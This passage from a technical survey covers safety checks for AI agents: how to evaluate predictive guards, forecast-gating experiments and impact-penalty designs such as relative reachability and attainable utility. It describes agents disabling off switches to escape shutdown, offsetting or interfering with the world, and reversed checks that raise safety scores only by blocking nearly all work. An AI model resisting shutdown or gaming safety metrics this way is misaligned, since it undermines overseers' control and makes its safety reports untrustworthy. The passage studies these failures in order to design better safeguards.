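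Test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful cases than ordinary work does, so warnings look more reliable in testing than they would be in use. When SeerGuard, the check for phone agents, was tested on equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, 66.4% of its warnings were correct. If only 1% of runs were unsafe and its error rates stayed the same, about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

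Calculating recall, the share of unsafe steps caught, from accuracy and the false alarm rate also requires knowing what share of the steps were unsafe. Chen and colleagues reported 90.6% accuracy and a 4.5% false alarm rate when they had SafePred label individual steps. Based on those figures, SafePred caught a little under half of the unsafe steps if one step in ten was unsafe, and 79% if three in ten were.

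### How much testing a low harm rate takes

A clean test record is weak evidence that harm is rare unless the test was very large. If each trial has probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

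p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications with a new technique. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above about 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. One harmful result raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 trials. SafePred broke no rules on the 44 desktop tasks with delayed harm, but that result is compatible with a violation rate of up to 6.6%.

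These numbers assume that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many versions of the same scenario, and an agent that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30,000 trials carry roughly as much information as 8,800 independent ones. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises a similar point about safety results that AI developers have published. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task, which can't stand in for the same number of independent trials. A reported rate of 0% may also be a rounded figure,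 so without the number of trials a reader can't tell whether there were no failures or just a few.

The trials must also resemble the work the agent will do. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no limit on harm in deployment unless something links the two. Thirty thousand harmless deletions on test drives don't show that deletions will be harmless on an office drive where a payroll program reads from the old folders, if no test drive had such a program.

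Measuring recall is harder still because it requires harmful cases. To show with 95% confidence that a check catches at least 99% of harmful actions, a tester needs about 300 harmful cases, and the check must flag every one. If harm occurs naturally once in 10,000 actions, finding 300 cases takes about three million actions. Testers therefore stage the harmful cases, so they measure recall only on harms they thought to stage.

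### Forecasts as advice and as a veto

Most published tests of predictive checks report only how the agent performed with the check in place. Zhao and colleagues also examined whether the forecasts were accurate and whether the agents used them sensibly.

The experiments used two simulated environments, HarnessAudit and IS-Bench. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report or handling a complaint. Its safety score, from 0 to 100, drops when the agent uses tools or records without permission or passes information to the wrong place. Its completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. IS-Bench consists of household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, and checks whether the agent takes precautions, such as switching the fan off first.

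Four language models served as agents, one each from the Qwen, Gemini, GLM and GPT families. In the main experiments, the same model produced both an agent's actions and its forecasts. Each agent worked under three conditions: no forecasts, advisory forecasts that it could request and then ignore, and binding forecasts, where a gate could block an action and rechecked every revision.

The environments' own permission rules applied throughout. The table gives the safety score, then the completion score, for the digital workflows.

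| Agent | No forecast | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Binding forecasts raised the safety score of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT, but only slightly for Qwen and not at all for Gemini. None of the agents came close to a perfect safety score.

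Advisory forecasts had no consistent effect. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, since Qwen with no forecast scored 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in three sets of runs. But advice lowered Qwen's safety score in all three sets, by 3.4 points with its own forecasts, 5.9 with Gemini's and 4.8 with those of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Binding forecasts from Gemini and DeepSeek raised Qwen's score by 2.7 and 3.7 points, less than the 8.3 it gained from its own. These two runs show no advantage in using a different model to catch mistakes that the agent's own model overlooks.

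The household results were worse. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent completed the task with its safety confirmed, then the share in which it completed the task whether or not its safety was confirmed.

| Agent | No forecast | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% / 77.6% | 24.2% / 77.6% | 22.4% / 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% / 96.2% | 20.0% / 96.8% | 33.0% / 92.6% |
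| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% / 98.7% | 28.9% / 96.6% | 21.2% / 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% / 97.5% | 22.0% / 95.0% | 26.0% / 94.0% |

Only Gemini did clearly better with binding forecasts, and even that gain is doubtful. Its percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs with no forecast and 31 in 94 with binding forecasts, so the rate rose because fewer runs were scored. If the agent got stuck in most of the missing runs, the check did not make it safer. GPT never asked for a forecast in the advisory setting, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower there than when no forecast was available, so chance or the presence of an unused tool can evidently also move these scores by several points.

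Binding forecasts also greatly increased token use. On the digital workflows, the average task used about 135,000 tokens with no forecast, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with binding forecasts, more than six times the original number. On the household tasks, binding forecasts roughly tripled token use, from 45,000 to 141,000. Part of the increase comes from calling a language model for every proposed action. *DreamGuard* (2026) replaces that call with a small recurrent network that keeps a running estimate of risk. Each check then takes less computation, but the agent still uses tokens to revise whatever the check blocks.

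### Recall at longer horizons

To test the forecasts separately from the agents, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of recorded runs. Each model saw the history and the next proposed action, then judged whether a particular action would break a safety rule. That action could be the proposed one or any of the next five in the digital workflows, and the proposed one or either of the next two in the household tasks. Every model made these judgements both directly and after writing out the intermediate steps.

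Several models' recall dropped sharply after the first action while their accuracy hardly changed. Most actions were safe, so a model could miss many of the risky ones without losing much accuracy. The models also became worse at naming the rule that the agent would break, which matters because an agent given the wrong reason may fix the wrong thing. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model built to simulate agent environments, kept fairly steady recall when it judged directly, and some models recovered at later steps in the household tasks.

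Choosing a forecaster by accuracy can therefore be a mistake. When Qwen3.5-27B forecast six actions ahead with the task's full rules in its prompt, writing out the intermediate steps gave higher accuracy but lower recall than judging directly. Access to the right rules also mattered. In the household tasks, models with only general safety advice or rules from other tasks often had high accuracy but weak recall.

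The scoring makes long forecasts look somewhat worse than they would be in practice. Suppose an agent inspects a report, drafts a summary, publishes it with people's names in it and then confirms it has finished. Only the third action counts as risky. A model that predicts the publication one step late gets two answers wrong, even though it predicted the harm. Forecasts are also scored against what the agent did next in the recorded run, so a model loses marks for failing to predict the agent's choices, even if it can predict their effects. In live use, a warning would change those choices. A check that makes a new forecast before every action depends mainly on recall for the proposed action, except where an earlier step has already made the harm unavoidable.

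### What reversed forecasts did to the safety score

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts on the digital workflows to test whether the agents' safety depended on the forecasts' content. In four versions, they removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with filler of about the same length, or garbled its key words. The gate still received the original judgement of whether the action was risky in all four. A fifth version also reversed that judgement, so the gate blocked actions the model had classified as safe and allowed those it had classified as risky.

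They also replaced the forecast with the result of running the proposed action in a sandbox. The table again lists safety before completion.

| Feedback to the gate and agent | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Ordinary forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
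| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Every agent scored higher on safety with the reversed forecasts than with the ordinary ones, and Gemini's score was perfect. The scores rose because the reversed forecasts stopped nearly all the work, which left the agents few chances to publish anyone's private details.

In the example of 10,000 actions, the ordinary check blocks 180 actions and lets 60 harmful ones through. If someone reverses the check, it blocks the other 9,820 and allows the 180 it had flagged as risky, of which 40 are harmful. The number of harmful actions carried out falls from 60 to 40, even though the check now makes the opposite decision every time. The fault shows up in the rate of harm per action carried out, which rises from 0.6% to 22%.

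A higher safety score therefore doesn't prove that a forecast was informative. A better test is to compare the check with one that blocks the same number of actions at random, which would stop harmful actions only in proportion to how much it blocks. In the example, the ordinary check blocks 1.8% of actions and stops 40% of the harm, far more than random blocking would. The reversed check stops 60% of the harm but blocks 98.2% of actions, so it does worse than random blocking.

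Zhao and colleagues didn't include a random check, but the completion scores give some idea of how much of each safety gain came from obstruction. With ordinary forecasts, Qwen gained 8.3 points of safety and lost only 1.2 points of completion, so its forecasts probably picked out some harmful actions. GLM gained 10.1 points of safety but lost 8.4 points of completion, so much more of its gain could have come from doing less.

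Replacing the explanation with unrelated text raised Qwen's safety score by a further 3.5 points but cut its completion score by 10.5. GLM's scores moved in the same directions, while both of Gemini's fell. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains need not come from faithful use of a valid prediction. The results with reversed forecasts strongly support this conclusion. Because the real judgement of risk still controlled the gate, the results with unrelated text show only that Qwen and GLM could stay within the rules without the explanation but needed it to find another way to finish the task.

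Qwen and GLM were no safer with an action's tested outcome from the sandbox than with a forecast of it, so more accurate forecasts of single actions would probably not have helped these agents much. For Gemini, the sandbox raised the safety score by 10.2 points over the ordinary forecast and slightly raised completion, so inaccurate forecasts were a large part of its problem. All three agents still committed violations, since a safe result for one action doesn't make later steps safe.

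An agent can misuse a forecast by treating a limited assurance as general approval. In one advisory run, an agent had prepared a compliance filing and asked for a forecast because a formal filing is irreversible. The forecast predicted no violations, mainly because the report contained no private data, so the agent filed it. The evaluator then recorded a breach of a rule about access to other cases.

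In one simulated household run with binding forecasts, the agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned an instruction to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow that strip to be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecast still identified the strip as live but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action and the run failed its safety check. The agent had tried to follow the advice, and the forecaster had lowered its risk estimate although the danger hadn't changed. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless present the case as a failure to turn a forecast into safe action.

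The study has other limits. Both environments are simulations, and an agent's score depends on which rules the evaluators wrote down. Three of the four agents ran on small or fast models in their families, and stronger models may use forecasts better. The forecasters in the live tests were prompted general models, so the results may not apply to models trained to forecast, such as the one Xiong and colleagues built. The tampering experiments covered only three agents and only the digital workflows.

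### When accurate forecasts don't help

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had access to correct forecasts. An agent could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real. The tasks were crossing a grid without falling in, finding the way to a place, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The study measured task success rather than safety, but a mistake in Sokoban or on the grid can be as irreversible as a mistaken deletion.

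With access to the copy, the average success rate fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models and stayed the same for one. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by 1 and 2 points. GPT-5's average gain was small, but its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the grid and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban.

Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in nearly every task and lost 8 points, while GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate each action before taking it, average success fell on every kind of task, and by more than when simulation was optional.

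Agents that simulated more often also failed more often. Simulation may not have caused the failures, because an agent that is already struggling has more reason to simulate. But the records show that agents got stuck in loops, simulating and replanning without making progress. GPT-4o sorted the failures into types, so the shares of each type are only as reliable as its judgement. Li and colleagues found a similar result in an online shopping test, where GPT-4-turbo gained less from up to fifty simulated checkouts than from two.

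Qian and colleagues found that agents often simulate a single plan to confirm it, most clearly in a separate set of questions about images. If the plan rests on a wrong assumption, a plausible simulation can make the agent more confident in it. They suggest having agents simulate several options and compare the results, and training them to decide when a simulation is worth running, with penalties for repeated calls. Most of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's gains suggest that newer ones may need less of this training.

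SafePred's results look much better than any of these, with compliance of 97.6% or more on both test sets and more completed tasks. Obstruction can't explain these results, because it would have reduced the number of completed tasks. One difference is that Chen and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-Max, to advise an agent running on GPT-4o, whereas the agents in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments received forecasts from their own model. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because HarmonyGuard, the reactive check, also ran on Qwen3-Max and improved the results by less.

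SafePred also differs in rewriting the agent's plan when it predicts a risk. Without this step, compliance on the tasks with delayed harm was 93.2%, the same as with no check, and completion was slightly lower. When the agent got the new plan but not the specific advice about the risky action, compliance was 100%, but it completed only 7 of the 44 tasks. Both kinds of guidance therefore mattered, so measuring how much of the gain came from foresight would require giving the agent equally detailed instructions from Qwen3-Max that weren't based on a forecast.

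## Measuring impact against a baseline

Even a perfect forecast doesn't establish whether the outcome is acceptable. The checks described so far compare forecasts with written safety rules or rely on examples that somebody labelled safe or unsafe, so they can miss any harm that nobody thought to include. An impact measure counts changes from the baseline in general, so it doesn't need a list of particular harms. If deleting temporary files and moving the payroll folder would free the same amount of disk space, the office agent should delete the temporary files, because that changes fewer other things.

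### Task reward minus a penalty

Most proposals score an action a in state s as

score = r(s, a) − λ · d(s′; b)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the state that follows the action, b is the baseline state, and d is the deviation measure, which is how far s′ is from b. The conservatism parameter λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of deviation. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the baseline, the deviation measure and λ as three separate design decisions, and a bad choice of any one can spoil the result.

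Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use two examples to explain why they penalize irreversible changes instead of banning them. An agent crossing a room can save a moment by walking into a vase, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban would protect the vase but rule out the omelette. With a penalty, the reward for making the omelette can be larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the moment saved is worth less than the penalty for breaking the vase.

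In most of this research, the score is the reward an agent learns from. A predictive check could compute the same score from forecasts, but it would need two for each action, one of what follows the action and one of the baseline. If each forecast of an event's probability can be off by 0.1, the difference between them can be off by 0.2, which is enough to hide a small effect or make one appear where there is none.

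### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began. This works if the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Otherwise, the agent can have a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In their simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt. An office agent with the same baseline would have a reason to stop colleagues from deleting their own drafts.

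The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can take the vase off, collect the reward, and then remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The office agent might free the disk and then fill it again, because the disk would have been full if the agent had done nothing.

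*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the state the agent has reached. The agent incurs one penalty for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

A comparison over a single step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given point on. The measure compares the rollout that starts after the action with the one that starts after doing nothing for that step.

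Turner and colleagues give an example in which the difference is very large. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the measure tracks how long the agent could stay on. With the discount used in their experiments, disabling the switch at the first step gives a value of 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step, so the penalty is only 1. Comparing full rollouts, in which the waiting agent is shut down, gives a penalty close to 250.

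### When undoing is wanted, and when doing nothing is dangerous

The stepwise baseline removes every reason to undo an earlier action, including good reasons. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. In the inaction baseline, the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

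Each baseline therefore handles one of the vases and fails with the other. Saving the vase from the belt was the agent's task, while opening the door was only a step toward completing the task. An agent should keep the results it was asked to produce and clean up after the steps it took to produce them, but neither baseline distinguishes those results from those steps.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that designers use the inaction baseline and design the task reward to discourage the agent from undoing its work. The agent would earn reward for as long as the vase is intact, instead of once for removing it from the belt, so it would lose more reward by putting the vase back than it would save in penalties. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be high enough to outweigh the penalty for new side effects.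 Many tasks have no state that counts as finished. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to identify which effects follow from the goal and protecting only those from being undone, but they regard extending this to tasks without a clear goal state as an open problem.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the baseline restarts after a fixed number of steps. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it opened a minute ago, but not to reverse a year-old change that other people have come to rely on. However, the penalty would not cover harm from an earlier action that appears only after the baseline restarts.

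Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is possible and reasonably safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably causes a crash. A measure that counts only losses compared with the baseline penalizes almost nothing short of a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that such an agent could spill coffee all over the car without a penalty. A measure that also counts gains heavily penalizes steering, because steering preserves so much that the crash would destroy. Similarly, in office work, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable.

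Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, which an expert may have to design for each task. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent doesn't cause those outcomes. Their view makes sense for deciding whether an agent caused a side effect, but it is less useful for governing an agent that has already taken over a task, since people then depend on it to continue.

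Rollouts that assume inaction cause a related problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent considering a jump would have to assume that it does nothing about landing. They suggest forecasting what the agent would really do next, but the penalty would then depend on how well the check predicts the agent's later choices.

### Why every action can look large

In a chaotic environment, a small initial change grows until the whole state is different. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which can alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. If the deviation measure counts all of these effects, harmless and harmful actions both get huge penalties, and doing nothing is the only option that avoids a penalty.

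A small calculation shows why adjusting λ can't fix this. Suppose a harmless action earns a reward of 10, a harmful shortcut earns 11, and doing nothing earns 0. In a calm environment the harmless action has a deviation of 1 and the shortcut 3. The agent prefers the harmless action to the shortcut if

10 − λ > 11 − 3λ

which means that λ must be above 0.5. It prefers the harmless action to doing nothing if λ is below 10. Any value between 0.5 and 10 works.

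Suppose chaotic effects add 99 to both deviations, making them 100 and 102. λ must still be above 0.5 for the agent to avoid the shortcut, but it must now be below 0.1 for the agent to prefer the harmless action to doing nothing. No value satisfies both conditions. Below about 0.11 the agent takes the shortcut, and above that it does nothing. If a designer starts with a high λ and lowers it until the agent acts, the first action it takes will be the harmful shortcut.

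Better prediction can make this worse. A crude world model that leaves out the effects on the weather gives deviations of 1 and 3, while a model accurate enough to trace them gives 100 and 102. Lindner and colleagues reject limiting the agent's predictions, because the agent needs them to avoid real side effects. They add that sensitivity to rare actions, such as firing a weapon, is less of a problem, since an agent can do most jobs without them.

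One possible remedy is to describe the world more coarsely, for example by total sales instead of each customer's purchases. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein recommended this in a 2017 paper, an early one on low-impact AI. But chaotic effects can show up in coarse descriptions too, as they do in the weather, and a more capable system may develop more detailed descriptions of its own. Naiff and Goel would count only predictable effects, but more effects become predictable as the model improves.

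Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested comparing probabilities. Moving a chair may change which days are rainy next year, but it doesn't change the probability of rain on any given day by an amount anyone could estimate. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues considered this approach promising but knew of no working version.

The year before, Krakovna and colleagues had given a reason to be cautious about comparing probabilities. Suppose a person who walks through a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and not to break the vase in the others. Comparing probabilities doesn't ensure this, because an agent that always caught the vase when the person knocked it, and broke it itself one time in ten, would also leave the probability of a broken vase at 10%. Ruling that out requires holding chance events fixed and working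 out what would have happened on that particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to do this outside a simulator.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

A deviation measure also has to give larger numbers to larger effects. An obvious choice is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

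R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

where π is a policy, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or 0.729, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. With γ = 1, reachability is just the highest achievable probability of getting there at all. The simple measure, 1 − R(s′; b), rises to its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra cost.

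Relative reachability considers every state in the set S of all states, not just the baseline state:

d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(s′; s), 0)

The penalty is the average, over all states, of how much less reachable each state is from the agent's actual state than from the baseline, with gains counted as zero. Breaking a second vase makes more states unreachable and so increases the penalty.

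Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces states with objectives. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include anything people really want. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a now and then did its best for objective i. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

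d = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The numerator adds up the changes in what the agent could achieve, and the denominator makes the result independent of the scale of the rewards. Turner and colleagues hope that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary objectives will usually stay able to pursue the right one, so people can correct a badly chosen reward before the damage is permanent.

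Taking the absolute value means that gains count as well as losses. An agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to pursue nearly every objective, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalise the escape. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder changes that people want.

### Both measures on a three-cell grid

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of three cells, with a vase in the right-hand cell. At each step the agent can move left, move right or stay. Stepping into the right-hand cell breaks the vase permanently. The five possible states are the agent on the left or in the middle with the vase intact, and the agent in any of the three cells with the vase broken. The baseline is to stay. With γ = 0.9, reachability after each first move is as follows.

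| State to reach | After staying | After moving left | After moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle, vase intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Middle, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Left, vase broken | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.81 |

Moving left reduces the reachability of the last four states by 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.073. These losses total 0.344, and dividing by five gives a relative reachability penalty of about 0.07. Moving right reduces the reachability of the first two states to zero, a total loss of 1.9, so the penalty is 0.38. With γ = 1, the penalty is zero for moving left, which is reversible, and 2/5, or 0.4, for moving right, which is irreversible.

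For attainable utility, suppose there are three auxiliary objectives. Each gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with its condition met, and the discount factor is again 0.9.

| Condition | Q for staying | Q for moving left | Q for moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in left cell | 8.1 | 9 | 7.29 |
| Vase intact | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Agent in right cell | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |

Moving left changes the three values by 0.9, 0 and 0.81, a total of 1.71. Dividing by 26.2, the sum of the first column, gives a penalty of 0.07. Moving right changes them by 0.81, 9 and 0.9, a total of 10.71, and the same division gives a penalty of 0.41. Leaving aside anything that happens later, if the task paid a single reward of 0.3 for stepping right, the agent would do so when λ was below about 0.73 and refuse when λ was higher.

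The result depends on which objectives the designer includes. Without the objective about the vase, both moves change the total by 1.71 out of 16.2 and get the same penalty, 0.11, so the measure no longer distinguishes breaking the vase from a harmless step. Relative reachability includes the vase automatically because it counts every state. But it gives every state equal weight, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from people. Whether any such measure can work without human values is a question about value coverage.

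### What the first experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents in small gridworlds, including the sushi restaurant, the vase on the belt and a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. In the box room, the short route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. The simple measure, difficulty of returning to the baseline, failed in this room with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility both succeeded. With the starting-state baseline, however, the agent took the sushi under both of these measures, and with the inaction baseline it put the vase back on the belt under most versions. Both measures worked in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

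The agents had an accurate model of what would happen if they did nothing. The researchers also chose λ separately for each penalty and world, using a measure of good behaviour that the agents couldn't see. The results therefore show how well each design can perform with a suitable λ, but a designer without that measure may not find such a value.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility with 30 randomly generated objectives in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. In the table, "yes" means the best possible outcome.

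| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same, counting only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
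| Same, learned without a world model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The comparison doesn't show that attainable utility is the better measure, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The agent in the last row had no world model, so it couldn't compare rollouts, and it disabled its off switch, which shows the value of prediction.

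In the crate world, as few as five random objectives were enough to prevent the side effect. The agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1, because the penalty and the reward for reaching it were both exactly 1. Reaching the goal was penalized because it ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing more for any auxiliary objective.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

These gridworlds had only dozens of states. The test suite *SafeLife* is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a board lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the board and earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. The board also has fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward, and the agent can destroy them just by going near them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the suite, warned that impact measures needed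 more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020) tried attainable utility on four SafeLife tasks. Their single auxiliary objective was to maximise a number that a neural network had learned to compute from pictures of the board, with no information about the green patterns. They scored side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end with where they would have been if the board had evolved on its own, so the scoring used an inaction baseline too. The table compares the agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

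| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These were good results for boards with billions of possible states, but the researchers tested the agents on the same boards used for training. They also tested a simple penalty for any change from the starting state. On the second and third tasks, where nothing changed by itself, that penalty prevented more side effects than attainable utility did, though the agent earned less reward. On the fourth task, where the board did change by itself, the starting-state baseline failed again, and the agent usually earned no reward.

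Nobody has a firm explanation for why one meaningless objective was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many objectives harder to achieve, so almost any objective can be used to detect the damage. But adding more objectives made the results worse, although it had improved them in the gridworlds. In a separate test on the first task, the agent became more cautious as λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving.

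### Future tasks and later proposals

Krakovna and colleagues rebuilt relative reachability in 2020 from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want to do something else in the same place later. An agent that breaks the vase can't put flowers in it. Their method gives the agent extra reward for remaining able to carry out a future task i, drawn at random from all possible goal states. In its simplest form this reward is proportional to

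Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^(Nᵢ(s))]

where F(i) is the probability of task i and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from state s. This version brings back interference, because the agent earns more if it saves the sushi for some future task.

They therefore imagined a second agent that had followed the baseline policy, and gave credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. If the second agent is in state b, the exponent becomes the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(b). Being faster than the second agent brings no extra credit, so the agent can't get more credit than it would by following the baseline. In a deterministic world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. On the three-cell grid, the average future-task value is 0.868 after staying, 0.799 after moving left and 0.488 after moving right. Compared with staying, moving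 left lowers the value by 0.07 and moving right lowers it by 0.38, the same as the relative reachability penalties.

In the experiments, an exact version with the baseline avoided both interference and side effects in every gridworld small enough for it to run. An approximate version that used a neural network interfered with the sushi in 5% of episodes, compared with 64% without the baseline. It still caused an average of 0.12 side effects per episode in a world with one vase and 1.04 in a puzzle with three boxes. In the puzzle, an agent without the extra reward caused 3. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start also caused 3, because collecting the coins was irreversible and further side effects could not reduce its reward.

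Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and colleagues that penalises only the change in distance from the baseline at each step. If Dₜ is the distance at step t and the discount is γ, the penalties add up to

Σₜ γᵗ(γDₜ₊₁ − Dₜ) = γᵀD_T − D₀

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total penalty depends only on the final state, and an agent incurs no total penalty for opening a door if it closes it again. With the inaction baseline, however, the agent would also lower its total penalty by putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

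Naiff and Goel suggest training a model on human ratings of impact, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit the model's mistakes. They found little research on what happens to an impact measure when the agent revises its world model, or on how to stop an agent from adopting a world model in which its effects look small. SafePred, one of the 2026 checks for language-model agents, looks for irreversible obstacles, which is close to the idea behind reachability, but it doesn't calculate a distance from a baseline.

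### Acting through a helper

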